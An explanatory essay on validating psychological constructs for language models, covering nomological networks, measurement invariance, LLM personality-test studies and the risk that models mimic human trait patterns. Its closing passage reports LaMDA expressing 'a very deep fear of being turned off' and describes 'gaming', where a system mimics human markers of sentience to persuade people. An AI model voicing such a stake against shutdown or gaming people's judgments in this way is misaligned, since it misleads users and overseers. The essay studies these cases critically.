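# Building a nomological network for language-model traits without a borrowed human theory

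## What a nomological network is and why language models lack a ready-made one

A nomological network is the set of predicted relations that gives a psychological concept its meaning and lets researchers check whether a test measures it. Psychologists need such networks for qualities they cannot observe directly, such as anxiety or intelligence. For example, a theory might predict that anxious people sweat more when threatened with failure and that anxiety is unrelated to social class. If the theory is right, scores on a good anxiety test should rise with sweating and be unrelated to class.

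Researchers now give similar tests to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and report scores for reasoning, anxiety and sycophancy (a tendency to tell users what they want to hear). Each score needs the same kind of check, but the predictions that psychologists would normally check it against come from research on people.

### Constructs and the missing true value

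A construct is a quality that psychologists infer from many observations and never observe directly. The idea of the nomological network goes back to Cronbach and Meehl's (1955) *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, which defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Saying that a person has the attribute means predicting that, in situation X, they will act in manner Y with some probability.

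Some tests don't need a nomological network. An employer who wants to know whether a block-handling test picks out good workers can hire a group, wait a year and compare their test scores with their output. Output is the criterion, the independent result the test has to predict, so the employer doesn't need to know what the test measures.

A construct usually has no single criterion that can settle whether a measure of it is correct. An experimenter could define hunger as hours since the last meal, but an animal that has been running is hungrier than one that has been asleep, so the hours are only a rough sign of what the experimenter means by hunger. In Cronbach and Meehl's other example, a psychologist suspects that patients who count the dots in a test figure are compulsively rigid, and checks the idea against a psychiatrist's ratings. One patient counts no dots, but the psychiatrist rates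 him as rigid, partly because he leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. Straightening a blotter is no better a sample of rigidity than counting dots, so the rating is also a fallible measure. Any better standard used to check the rating would itself need to be checked against another standard.

A poor criterion can still be a useful place to start. People first judged temperature by touch, and they accepted the mercury thermometer because its readings roughly agreed with touch. Those readings then turned out to be far more regular than touch. Different observers read the same value, and samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Physicists later explained why mercury expands with heat, and by then nobody would have corrected a thermometer by touch. Cronbach and Meehl saw the same history in intelligence testing, where psychologists first validated the tests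 against teachers' judgments of their pupils and later stopped treating those judgments as the standard.

### What Cronbach and Meehl proposed

Cronbach and Meehl used the whole theory in place of the missing criterion. To make clear what something is, they wrote, "means to set forth the laws in which it occurs". These laws may be statistical tendencies. Some relate one observation to another. In Cronbach and Meehl's invented data, for example, students whose palms sweat at the threat of failing psychology also sweat at the threat of failing mathematics. Other laws relate a construct to an observation, as when anxiety makes palms sweat, or relate two constructs, as a theory might hold that anxiety lowers self-confidence. Each relation is a link in the network, and its sign is positive, negative or none.

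Cronbach and Meehl also required that at least some of the links involve observations. A construct may be many steps of inference away from anything observable, but if constructs connect only to other constructs, no result could count against them.

Their example is a test, X, whose scores correlate at .50 with how much a student's palms sweat on hearing that he has failed an exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) Using X only to predict sweating needs no further justification. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, another person could reply that it might measure academic ambition. So they imagine further results, in which X correlates at .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at .68 with an existing anxiety scale, but negligibly with social class, vocational aim and values. Ambition should have correlated with at least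 some of those last three, so the negligible correlations make it fairly safe to reject that interpretation, and they support the anxiety interpretation as much as the positive correlations do.

This is a claim about meaning as well as testing, and not everyone accepts it. *The concept of validity*, by Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, gives a rival causal account, in which a test is valid only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause the variations in scores.

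### A reasoning test, link by link

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, applies the proposal to reasoning. He takes his network from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used account of human mental abilities. The theory places narrow tasks at the bottom, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 or judging whether a syllogism is valid. Above them are broad abilities, including reasoning, and at the top is a general factor that accounts for the correlations among those abilities. Freiesleben draws two links from this wider literature as illustrations. Reasoning should correlate positively with working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, and should be independent of emotional intelligence, the ability to recognise and handle emotions.

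Suppose a psychologist gives a few hundred people a new reasoning test, along with established tests of working memory and emotional intelligence, and finds that reasoning scores rise with working memory. That result jointly supports the claims that the new test measures reasoning, that the memory test measures memory, and that the theory is right to connect them. It does not prove any of them, because both tests might reward people who read instructions carefully. The second link helps test that explanation. Careful readers should also do better on the emotional intelligence test, so if reasoning scores show no relation to it, careful reading becomes a much weaker explanation.

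Now suppose the correlation with working memory comes out near zero. Cronbach and Meehl list three possible explanations: the test does not measure the construct, the theory that produced the prediction is false, or the study was badly designed. The result alone does not settle which is right, so the investigator has to rely on prior evidence. If many independent studies support the link, the investigator should doubt the new test, but if the test has a long record and the link is a guess, the investigator should revise the theory. Either way, the revised version needs to be tested on new data, since anyone can adjust a theory until it fits existing results.

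The other link, which predicts no relation between reasoning and emotional intelligence, could fail too. If the two correlated at .5, a critic might say that the reasoning test depends too heavily on vocabulary. But predicting no relation is as much a theoretical commitment as predicting a positive one, and it is also open to doubt. If a theory includes a general factor, we would expect abilities to correlate, so independence makes sense only if emotional intelligence falls outside the abilities that the factor covers. Psychologists could reasonably disagree about whether it does.

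Cronbach and Meehl wanted construct validation to estimate a degree of validity, not give a verdict of "valid". The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which allows rough bounds. Suppose a theorist defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at .40 with an arithmetic test. Then at least 16 per cent of the reliable variation in the creativity test's scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the same test correlates at .60 with performance on a laboratory puzzle that requires creativity, a tentative lower bound on the share due to creativity is 36 per cent. That share therefore lies somewhere between 36 and 84 per cent, a wide range that more studies would narrow.

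### Convergent and discriminant evidence

The names for the two halves of the reasoning example come from Campbell and Fiske's *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). Convergent evidence is agreement between measures that should agree, preferably measures that work in very different ways. Discriminant evidence is the lack of strong correlation between measures of things that should differ. Campbell and Fiske required both, because a test can fail by correlating too strongly with tests of other traits.

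They also pointed out that every test combines a trait with a method. A score on a courtesy questionnaire reflects both courtesy and how people respond to questionnaires. To separate the two, a researcher has to measure several traits by several methods and put all the correlations in one table. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly above zero, and more highly than measures that share neither trait nor method. Ideally, they should also correlate more highly than measures of different traits by the same method. The pattern of relations among the traits should look the same whichever method produced the scores.

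Real data often fell short. Campbell and Fiske went back to a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated one another and also took a word-association test. Peer ratings of courtesy correlated at .74 with peer ratings of honesty, but at .13 with the association test of courtesy. The peer ratings evidently reflected how children rate each other more than how courteous they were.

Campbell and Fiske's other example comes from the psychologist R. L. Thorndike, who in 1936 examined a test of social intelligence alongside a test of general mental alertness. Three of the social subtests correlated with one another at .30, .23 and .31. When Campbell and Fiske paired each one with the mental alertness subtest closest to it in format, the correlations were .31, .48 and .47. The social subtests had more in common with ordinary mental ability than with each other, so the data did not support social intelligence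 as a separate dimension. Freiesleben names social intelligence as an ability that a reasoning benchmark (a standard set of test questions for models) should not correlate with. In Thorndike's sample, tests meant to measure social intelligence did correlate with mental ability, and either the tests or the idea of a separate ability could be at fault.

### Psychology's networks are often loose

This approach works best with a firm theory behind it, and psychology has few such theories. Cronbach and Meehl admitted that psychologists work with "crude, half-explicit formulations" and that a construct in a sparse network has a correspondingly vague meaning. They wrote that psychologists would be able to say exactly what anxiety is once they knew all the laws about it.

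A nomological network can be vague, as one scale from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long psychiatric questionnaire, shows. Its designers built the scale from patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Later studies found high scores among hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, and high-school students whose classmates thought them irresponsible. Cronbach and Meehl reported that clinicians familiar with the questionnaire would have guessed all of these results, so the clinicians were relying on some network. But Cronbach and Meehl also challenged the reader to write one short description that fits both the hunters and the actors.

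Meehl later complained that theories in the softer parts of psychology "come and go, more as a function of baffled boredom than anything else", a remark that *Concerns About Theorizing, Relevance, Generalizability, and Methodology Across Two Crises* sets beside similar complaints from his contemporaries. In *The Theory Crisis in Psychology*, Eronen and Bringmann (2021) explain the problem by arguing that psychologists often lack a large body of agreed facts that a theory must fit. Copernicus, by comparison, had to fit centuries of agreed observations of the planets, which ruled out nearly every possible theory. Their example from psychology is ego depletion, the claim that exerting self-control on one task leaves people with less of it for the next. Hundreds of studies seemed to support it, but a replication across many laboratories found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which is close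 to zero.

Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity with nomological networks, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* recommends replacing the picture of theories as nomological networks with a more pragmatic one, in which theories might be networks connected by explanation. That dispute is about what a theory is, and a researcher who sides with the critics still needs to state which measures should be related and which should not.

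The value of borrowing a human network therefore depends on the trait. The theory behind reasoning tests is among the best supported in psychology, but there is much less well-supported theory to borrow for a trait like self-control.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that might come next. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

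Developers first train a base model only to predict the next token in an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This objective has no term for honesty or calm. But the text has millions of authors, and predicting it well requires different continuations for an angry forum post and a doctor's letter, so a base model can write in the manner of either one. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, as if the first had come from an exam paper.

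Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers first train it further on example conversations in which an assistant replies helpfully. They then have the model produce many replies and reinforce the better ones. Human raters or another model may judge the replies, and for tasks like programming an automatic check can test whether the answer works. The resulting model normally replies as one character, the Assistant, with a fairly steady tone and a set of things it declines to do. Because post-training starts from the base model's weights, much of what the model learned from text remains, and a user can often get it to write as somebody else.

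The phrase "the model's anxiety" is ambiguous because "the model" could mean the base model, the Assistant, or whatever character a particular prompt brings out.

### Where the links could come from

Every link in a nomological network comes from some theory, if only a rough one, and the developed theories of traits such as reasoning and anxiety describe humans. Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as an attribute "of people". The human theory of abilities summarises how scores vary among people, who all have human brains and human childhoods. Models vary for other reasons, including the text they learned from and the replies their developers rewarded, so scores that rise and fall together in people may not do so in models.

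The link that psychologists expect between reasoning and working memory may not hold in language models. Freiesleben notes that some studies suggest these models score extremely high on reasoning and very low on working memory. One such model would not refute the link, because a correlation describes a group. The proper check is whether, across many models, those that reason better also have better working memory. If that check failed, Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, since their design is still immature. That is a fair criticism of the benchmarks, but Cronbach and Meehl trusted a network over a test because of the network's record of successful predictions, and this network built its record on people. For language models, both the benchmarks and the network are therefore in doubt.

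Freiesleben would nonetheless begin with the human theory and revise it as results come in. Others object, partly because measurement invariance may not hold, meaning that a test may not relate to the underlying trait in the same way in models as in people. The alternative is a theory specific to language models that explains how they come to behave as they do. Researchers can look for its links in four places. Training is the most obvious, since a developer who rewards replies that please raters has some reason to expect more sycophancy. Persona accounts treat the Assistant as one of many characters a model can simulate, and they predict that traits that go together in a character will go together in the model. A model's internals, the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and producing a reply, may show that two traits depend on the same pattern, in which case changing one should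 also change the other. Observed behaviour can suggest links that no theory predicted, once researchers have measured many traits in many models and seen which vary together.

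## Deciding whether to start from human theory

Freiesleben would start from human theory and revise it. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, would build new tests for models, and new constructs where human ones don't fit. The two approaches have more in common than that title suggests. Their advice differs most when a link from human theory doesn't hold in models.

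### The case for borrowing

Freiesleben's main reason for starting from human theory is that people interpret a model's scores as they would a person's. Someone who hears that a model reasons well will assume, for instance, that it also has a good memory. Readers will make such assumptions however researchers define reasoning, but researchers who define it by its links to other traits in humans at least test them.

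A mature theory also helps researchers decide what to cover. Benchmark designers often use whatever data is easy to get, so they can miss whole parts of an ability. In the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a reasoning score is a weighted combination of narrow tasks, and reasoning is related to working memory, processing speed, visual processing and long-term retrieval. Researchers who start from this theory have several predictions before they write any questions. These predictions are easier to check in language models than in people, because a researcher can run one model on as many benchmarks as the budget allows, while it is hard to bring the same people back for test after test.

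Freiesleben wants to borrow the human theory but not the human tests. He warns against giving models the Stanford–Binet or another established intelligence test, because the questions may appear in the models' training data, and a high score could then reflect memorized answers.

Freiesleben accepts that reasoning may relate to other abilities differently in a model than in a person. This creates a difficulty for his main reason for using the word "reasoning", which is its ordinary meaning. If links give a construct its meaning, revising the links also revises the meaning. Suppose researchers delete the link between reasoning and working memory because it fails across many models. "Reasoning" in their papers then means something a little different from what it means to a newspaper reader, who still expects a good reasoner to keep track of a long argument. One deletion may do little harm,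 but after several the word no longer has its ordinary meaning. Freiesleben gives no rule for deciding when that has happened.

### What a human test assumes

Sühr and colleagues compare giving a model a human personality test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but nobody would take a reading of 0 to mean that the robot had died. They say it is an ontological error, a mistake about what kind of thing one is studying, to treat a model's score as a measurement of the human trait without first checking that the test works on models.

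Their argument rests on how psychologists make a test. Psychologists write items (single questions or statements), give them to a sample from some population, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, estimate how strongly each item reflects the trait, throw out the weak ones and try again. Each item that survives has an equation:

X = α + λξ + ε

X is a person's answer to the item, such as how far they agree, from 1 to 5, that they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. ξ (xi) is the person's actual level of the trait, here open-mindedness, which nobody can observe. The loading λ is how much the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept α is the expected answer when ξ is zero, and ε covers everything else that affects the answer, such as mood or a misread word.

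Scoring a test means inferring ξ from X, which requires α and λ, and psychologists estimated both from people. If λ is close to zero in models, a high answer carries almost no information about the trait. If α is higher in models because they tend to agree with any statement, a model will get a higher score than a person with the same amount of the trait.

Measurement invariance is the condition that rules this out. Sühr and colleagues use a definition by the psychometrician William Meredith:

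F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here F is the distribution of answers, y is any level of the trait and g is a group. The condition holds when members of group g with trait level y have the same distribution of answers as everyone with that level. For example, a bathroom scale is invariant between men and women if a man and a woman who both weigh 70 kilograms get the same reading. If invariance fails between people and models, either the test is flawed or the trait works differently in models, assuming they have it at all.

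One weaker version of the condition, metric invariance, requires only that the loadings match. This may be enough for a nomological network, because most of its links are correlations, and adding the same amount to everyone's answers does not change a correlation.

Sühr and colleagues use a statement about being inventive as an example. Its loading on open-mindedness was .60 in a sample of 470 people and .25 when they gave GPT-4 the whole 60-item questionnaire 100 times. The trait therefore explains 36 per cent (.60 squared) of the variation in people's answers to the item and about 6 per cent (.25 squared) in GPT-4's.

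I'd not lean hard on this example.

A hundred people differ in personality, but 100 runs of one model differ mainly because the model picks its words partly at random, so there may have been little real variation for the trait to explain. Sühr and colleagues had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time. They concede that treating one model as a population is open to dispute. The example shows that the questionnaire fails on repeated runs of GPT-4, but not how it would perform on a varied group of models.

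They make a more damaging point about averages. Researchers sometimes treat personality scores close to the human average as a sign that a model has a human-like personality. But on a 1-to-5 scale, human averages lie near the middle, between 2.89 and 3.66 in one reference sample. Questionnaires also include reversed items, so that agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers the extraversion score. A program that answered "agree" (4) to everything would get 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reversed ones. If the questionnaire had equal numbers of each, the program's average would be 3, which is within the range of the human averages.

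Much of this counts against reusing human questions, and Freiesleben would write new ones. Sühr and colleagues also object to borrowing the theory. Psychologists derived their list of traits by observing people, whose bodies and social lives shape how they behave. The traits worth distinguishing in models may be different, even if every human question worked.

Sühr and colleagues nonetheless concede that a claim about a trait with a clear human counterpart has to make sense within the network that psychologists established for humans. They imagine a team that announces "IntelliBench", a benchmark for general machine intelligence, and supports it by showing that its scores rise with scores on other intelligence benchmarks. All of those benchmarks might simply track how much computing power went into training. The team could define machine intelligence as the amount of computing power used,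 but readers would misunderstand the word. Freiesleben could accept this concession, since both sides hold that a researcher who uses the human word has to show the human links. When the links fail, Freiesleben would repair the benchmark or the network, while Sühr and colleagues would look for constructs that suit models better.

### Whether human links hold in models

Most of the evidence concerns personality, because questionnaires are easy to give to a model. The usual framework is the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood). In people the five traits are roughly independent, so the framework predicts no relation between many pairs of them, and a model is unlikely to match these predictions by accident.

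In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) first compared the answers of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with those of about a million people who had taken a personality test online. People who agree with a statement tend to disagree with its opposite, but the models often agreed with both. The resulting bias was 0.6 points for GPT-4 and 1.5 points for the other two. GPT-4's bias was larger than that of 89 per cent of people, but still within the human range.

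By default, each model gave nearly the same answers every time, so the researchers created variation by asking it to answer as 100 different characters, such as a vegan with a marketing job who practises yoga. When people answer this questionnaire, its items fall into five distinct groups, one for each trait, but none of the models produced that pattern.

The researchers also measured how well the human factor model fitted the answers, using an index that should reach .95. When they assumed a single factor behind each trait, GPT-4 scored .78 and people scored .79, both below the threshold. When they split each trait into three narrower ones, as the questionnaire's designers intended, the fit rose to .90 for people but fell to .55 for GPT-4. Because no language model's answers fitted well, the researchers could not formally compare loadings between people and models.

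That study shows how answers vary when one model plays many characters. In *Personality Without Persons*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) compared different models, which is closer to how psychologists compare people. They adapted a Big Five questionnaire, because the original human wording did not describe models adequately, and gave it to 244 models from 49 families. Four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of .92 or more. Two measures that correlate at .92 share about 85 per cent of their variation, so they can hardly be measuring separate traits.

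Zierahn and colleagues also found that differences between models accounted for only 3 per cent of the variation in scores. Because the models differed so little on this questionnaire, any correlation across models is hard to test.

The results in *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) look more encouraging at first. The researchers gave six base models and their six post-trained versions a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, the ability to control oneself and pursue goals. In the post-trained models, self-regulation rose with conscientiousness, openness, agreeableness and extraversion and fell with neuroticism, mostly as human research predicts. In the base models, only the links with conscientiousness and agreeableness were reliable.

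Post-training might have given the models a coherent personality. It might also have taught them to give the most flattering answer on every scale, which would produce the same five signs because the flattering answer is high on everything except neuroticism. The merged traits in Zierahn and colleagues' data favour this second explanation, as does their finding that post-training moved scores towards socially desirable traits. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, uses the term "factorial collapse" for cases where a bias towards desirable answers raises the correlations between items until distinct traits look like one.

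A trait should also predict behaviour. Han and colleagues gave 12 post-trained models tasks adapted from psychology. In one, the model decided how many cards to turn over in a game where some cards bring losses. In another, it answered a moral dilemma and then saw it again with a user's contrary opinion. Human research supplied the expected direction of each association between a trait and a task, for instance that extraverts take more risks. Only about 24 per cent of the associations were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those ran in the expected direction, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

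Larger models did somewhat better. The rate of agreement with the human direction was 64 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 per cent for GPT-4o and 82 per cent for Qwen3 235B, but only the last was clearly above chance. One such result among 12 models could be luck, or it could mean that stronger models come closer to the human pattern. The tasks may also partly explain the failures. Han and colleagues measured honesty partly by whether a model's stated confidence matched its accuracy, which many people would not call honesty.

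They also tried to change a trait directly by instructing the models to act as an agreeable character, which strongly raised their self-reported agreeableness. Agreeable people tend to give way to others. If the same were true of models, the instructions should also have made them give way to the user more often, but this effect was weak and inconsistent across three styles of instruction.

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models*, reached a similar result with tests of sexism, racism and morality on 17 models. The scores were moderately reliable when the items and prompts varied, but they did not match the models' behaviour on realistic tasks, and some correlations were negative. For a test of sexism, a negative correlation would mean that models with less sexist answers behaved in a more sexist way, which random noise would not normally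 produce.

The most favourable result for human theory comes from Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*. They identified units in several models whose activity differed between text showing high and low levels of a trait, then raised or suppressed those units while testing the models on six benchmarks. Human research predicts, for example, that openness and conscientiousness help performance and neuroticism harms it. The results ran in the predicted direction in 14 of 19 comparisons (74 per cent). If the comparisons were independent and equally likely to go either way, at least 14 would match the predictions about 3 per cent of the time. They were not independent, because the same altered models were tested on every benchmark.

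The figures are also inconsistent. Chen and colleagues used six benchmarks but report that openness matched the prediction on 7 of 8, and the percentages they give for openness, conscientiousness and neuroticism cannot all come from the same 19 comparisons. A larger problem is that all ten settings, high and low on each trait, raised instruction-following scores by 10.9 to 15.1 points and lowered scores on a set of hard reasoning tasks, by 39.5 points for low extraversion. Since introverted people do not lose their ability to reason, the more likely explanation is that the intervention damaged the model and that high extraversion came out ahead because it did less damage. A cleaner test would be whether scores for the high and low settings fall on opposite sides of the unaltered model's score, and on these two benchmarks they did not.

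Lin warns that even when a model's traits do correlate, the correlations can shift with the model, the wording of the prompt, the answer format or the randomness of its replies. In one case he describes, a model's self-reported personality correlated mostly weakly with how users perceived it during practical tasks, but correlated to varying degrees with how people rated the personality in its creative stories. Researchers therefore need to check a link in several settings before they add it to a network.

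### Keeping, testing or dropping the human network

These results count against the human theory of personality. They provide little evidence about the human theory of abilities, because none of the studies tested links among abilities, such as the one between reasoning and working memory. Ability tests also have right answers, so a model can't easily raise its score by agreeing or giving flattering answers. Keeping the human network is therefore easiest to defend for abilities. Freiesleben advises doubting the benchmark first, which a researcher could use to explain away every failure. But he also wants separately built benchmarks for the same task to agree with one another. If two working-memory benchmarks agree and neither correlates with reasoning across many models, the benchmarks are much harder to blame.

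The case for dropping the human network is strongest for personality. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren't Human*, checked models' answers to personality tests against six defining characteristics of personality and concluded that the answers fully met none of them. Sühr and colleagues suggest that anxiety or trust may be meaningless for models, and that models might differ clearly on dimensions that mean nothing in people. They would look for the ways models actually differ. Researchers could start with a questionnaire written from observed model behaviour. But a new construct begins with no links to other constructs, and researchers would have to decide which population of models it describes. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them versions of the same few originals.

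The evidence best supports treating the human network as one hypothesis and listing its predictions beside those of rival theories. For example, human research predicts that agreeableness and sycophancy rise together. An account based on training might predict no relation, because developers could reward agreement with users however the model describes its own character. Han and colleagues' weak result for agreeable characters fits the second prediction better. This approach takes more work, and it is useful only where a rival theory is specific enough to make a different prediction from the human one. Where the two predict the same result, finding it is weak evidence for the human theory, partly because models learned from human text and can reproduce its patterns.

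Researchers also have to decide what to call what they measure. Using the name of a human trait implies that the trait's links in people also hold in the model, whether or not anyone has tested them. Lin points out that anxiety in people presupposes an experience of time, a lasting self and a body that threats can harm, and nobody has established any of these for language models. Sühr and colleagues add that using the same word for the human trait and the model's makes it harder to compare studies or to predict what a model will do next.

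Lin's compromise is a "computational analog", which keeps a construct's role in the theory but acknowledges that the mechanism differs. For anxiety, a researcher might keep a link between threatening prompts and more cautious answers without claiming anything about feelings. But many readers will see the word "anxiety" and miss the qualification.

An invented name avoids the human connotations of a borrowed one, but it can hide the fact that the trait duplicates an existing one. Sühr and colleagues (2023) give the hypothetical example of "smartness", a new trait that correlates strongly with intelligence and predicts success at work equally well, so the new term adds nothing. A plain description is often safer than a borrowed or invented name. "Changes its answer when the user objects" is clumsier than "sycophancy", but it doesn't imply that the model wants approval.

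## Why agreement with human patterns can reward mimicry

A model's scores can match the human pattern because the model has a similar disposition, meaning a stable tendency to act in certain ways. They can also match through mimicry, where the model only reproduces what people have written about that disposition. Language models are unusually prone to mimicry because developers train them to predict human text, which is full of information about which traits go together.

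### What the training text contains

Some of that text is the questionnaires themselves. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) examined 21 models on four widely used questionnaires about personality, values, moral views and "dark" traits such as narcissism. When shown an item and asked which trait it measures, the models averaged 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing among five traits would give about 0.2. When asked to answer so as to reach a particular score on a five-point scale, they missed the target by 0.45 points on average, and GPT-5 missed by 0.10. Random answers would miss by 1.73 points on average.

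This shows that models could produce a chosen profile on demand, but not that they do so when simply asked to fill in the questionnaire. Some of the skill also doesn't depend on remembering the items, since anyone who reads English can guess that "is talkative" belongs to extraversion. Word-for-word recall was much weaker. When the models had to write out an item from its number, their versions were on average no closer to the real wording than a short definition of the trait was. GPT-5 was an exception, and it also filled in the missing key word for 79 per cent of items.

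The training text includes psychology textbooks and papers that state the links between traits and behavior outright, for instance that neurotic people worry more. The pattern would be there even without them, because novelists who write a character who frets before exams often have her sleep badly too. Suppose a researcher asks a model to answer a questionnaire as each of 200 characters. Training has made "I sleep badly" more probable after signs of worry, so the characters who agree with "I worry a lot" will tend to agree that they sleep badly. The researcher finds the same correlation that psychologists find in people. The correlation comes from how people write about worriers, and the model can produce it without any tendency to worry.

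### How much of the network is in the wording

The ALIGNS system gives a rough idea of how much of the human network someone could rebuild from words. Larsen, Yan and colleagues (2025) built it for psychologists, who can usually validate only 7 to 30 items at a time because respondents won't complete long surveys.

They further trained Llama3-8B, a base model, on survey items labeled with the construct they measure. They gathered about 349,000 items, more than half of them machine translations from a Finnish social science archive, and kept the 136,954 that had a construct name. Each training example contained two items from one construct and one from another. Training moved the model's internal representations of the first two closer together and pushed the third away. The training data did not include anyone's answers to the items.

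Larsen and colleagues then tested whether the system could identify items that measure the same construct. Their main measure is the chance that the system rates a random matching pair as more alike than a random non-matching pair, so guessing gives 0.5. ALIGNS scored 0.958, and Llama3-8B scored 0.905 before the extra training. Learning to predict ordinary text had already given the base model most of the ability to sort items into psychologists' constructs.

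Sorting items is the easier part of building a network, since it leaves open how the constructs relate to each other. Larsen and colleagues examined the relation between anxiety and depression using 66 items from PROMIS, a set of health questionnaires from the US National Institutes of Health. The average similarity was .75 among anxiety items, .78 among depression items and .68 between the two sets. PROMIS classifies "I felt indecisive" as anxiety and "I had trouble making decisions" as depression, yet their similarity was .87. When the researchers placed all 66 items among 17,180 others from behavioural medicine, most of them fell on a single dimension of emotional distress.

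Anxiety and depression often occur together in people too. Larsen and colleagues cite an estimate that at least 85 to 90 per cent of people with either condition also have the other. They treat the agreement with this human pattern as a success, which it is for a tool that helps psychologists, but it is a warning for anyone testing a language model. If a system can find this link in the wording, then a text predictor with neither trait could also produce anxiety and depression scores that rise together.

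ALIGNS doesn't show that wording contains the whole nomological network. Psychologists had already sorted its training items into constructs, so the labels reflected human theory. ALIGNS also measures only how similar sentences are to each other, which can't replace the measurements outside the questionnaire that Cronbach and Meehl included in their network, such as palm sweating and fraternity brothers' ratings.

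Larsen and others had earlier found that similarity in wording predicts how people's survey answers correlate, which suggests that part of the human network reflects language. A model that matches that part has matched something rather shallow even in people.

### Making a prediction risky

In *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990), Meehl argued that a theory gains support by correctly predicting something that would be a "damn strange coincidence" if the theory were false. *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science* retells his example of a weather forecaster. A correct forecast that it will rain at some point next April is unimpressive. Correctly naming the five days it will rain is more impressive, and correctly giving the millimetres for each day is more impressive still.

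Sühr and colleagues use Meehl's standard to criticize studies that compare a model's average personality scores with people's. Simple answering habits also produce averages like people's, so a match was likely whether or not the model had a personality. A mismatch would not have counted against the model having a personality either, because the researchers could say that its personality was different. Sühr and colleagues compare this problem to one with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a neural network supposedly relied on. The maps looked convincing until researchers got similar ones from networks with random weights.

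In Meehl's forecasting example, a more precise forecast is riskier because it is less likely to come true by luck. With a language model, mimicry can also make a prediction come true, and precision may not help rule it out. If a researcher predicts that two traits will correlate at .30 and they do, luck is an unlikely explanation, but mimicry explains the result quite well if that figure appears in a hundred published papers.

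The researcher needs a discriminating prediction, one on which the explanations disagree. Error Statistics' *Heads I win, tails you lose* (2015) describes a famous example, the 1919 solar eclipse, which astronomers used to test how far the sun bends light that just grazes it. One hypothesis predicted no bending, Newton's theory predicted 0.87 seconds of arc and Einstein's predicted 1.75. Because the predictions differed, a good enough photograph of stars near the eclipsed sun could favour one hypothesis over the others.

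The strength of such evidence has a simple formula. Let the odds be the probability that the model has the construct divided by the probability that it only mimics it. Then:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result | construct) ÷ P(result | mimicry)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a researcher starts undecided, at odds of 1, and considers two predictions. The probabilities here are invented.

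| Prediction | Probability if the construct is present | Probability under mimicry | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the construct if the prediction succeeds | Belief if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scores show the human pattern | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.14 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| A discriminating prediction | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.31 |

The human pattern is the safer prediction because it will probably appear whether or not the construct is present. For the same reason, finding it raises the researcher's probability that the construct is present only from 0.50 to 0.53. The discriminating prediction fails 40 per cent of the time even when the construct is present, but one success raises that probability to 0.86. Matching that with human-like patterns alone would take 14 independent successes, and these are unlikely to be independent because the same training text could have produced all of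 them.

Mimicry could explain the results of a study based on the Technology Acceptance Model, a theory that people intend to use new software if they find it useful and easy to use. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) reports that answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3 generally met the criteria for convergent, discriminant, predictive and external validity, and that GPT-4 and Llama 3 did better than their predecessors. But the theory dates from the 1980s and many papers repeat the links it proposes, so a language model could reproduce them without having any attitude to software. The improvement in stronger models fits mimicry just as well, because a better text predictor should reproduce a published pattern more exactly. The study does support the more modest claim that these models can reason consistently about how users' attitudes fit together.

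### The gaming problem in research on sentience

Scientists who study animal minds use similar reasoning, and the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch have explained why it fails for language models. Their essay in YFile (2023), the news site of York University in Toronto, starts from research on pain in animals such as crabs and octopuses. Scientists look for markers such as nursing a wound, giving up something valued to escape a harmful stimulus, or avoiding a place where the animal encountered one. No single marker is decisive, but when an animal shows many different markers, the best explanation is that it is sentient, meaning able to feel.

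In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, leaked conversations with a language model called LaMDA in which it mentioned "a very deep fear of being turned off". This would be evidence of fear if a person said it, but Andrews and Birch argue that it is no evidence in LaMDA's case, because the training text contains a lot of information about which descriptions of feelings people find believable. They call it gaming when a system that isn't sentient uses data from humans to mimic behaviour likely to persuade people that it is.

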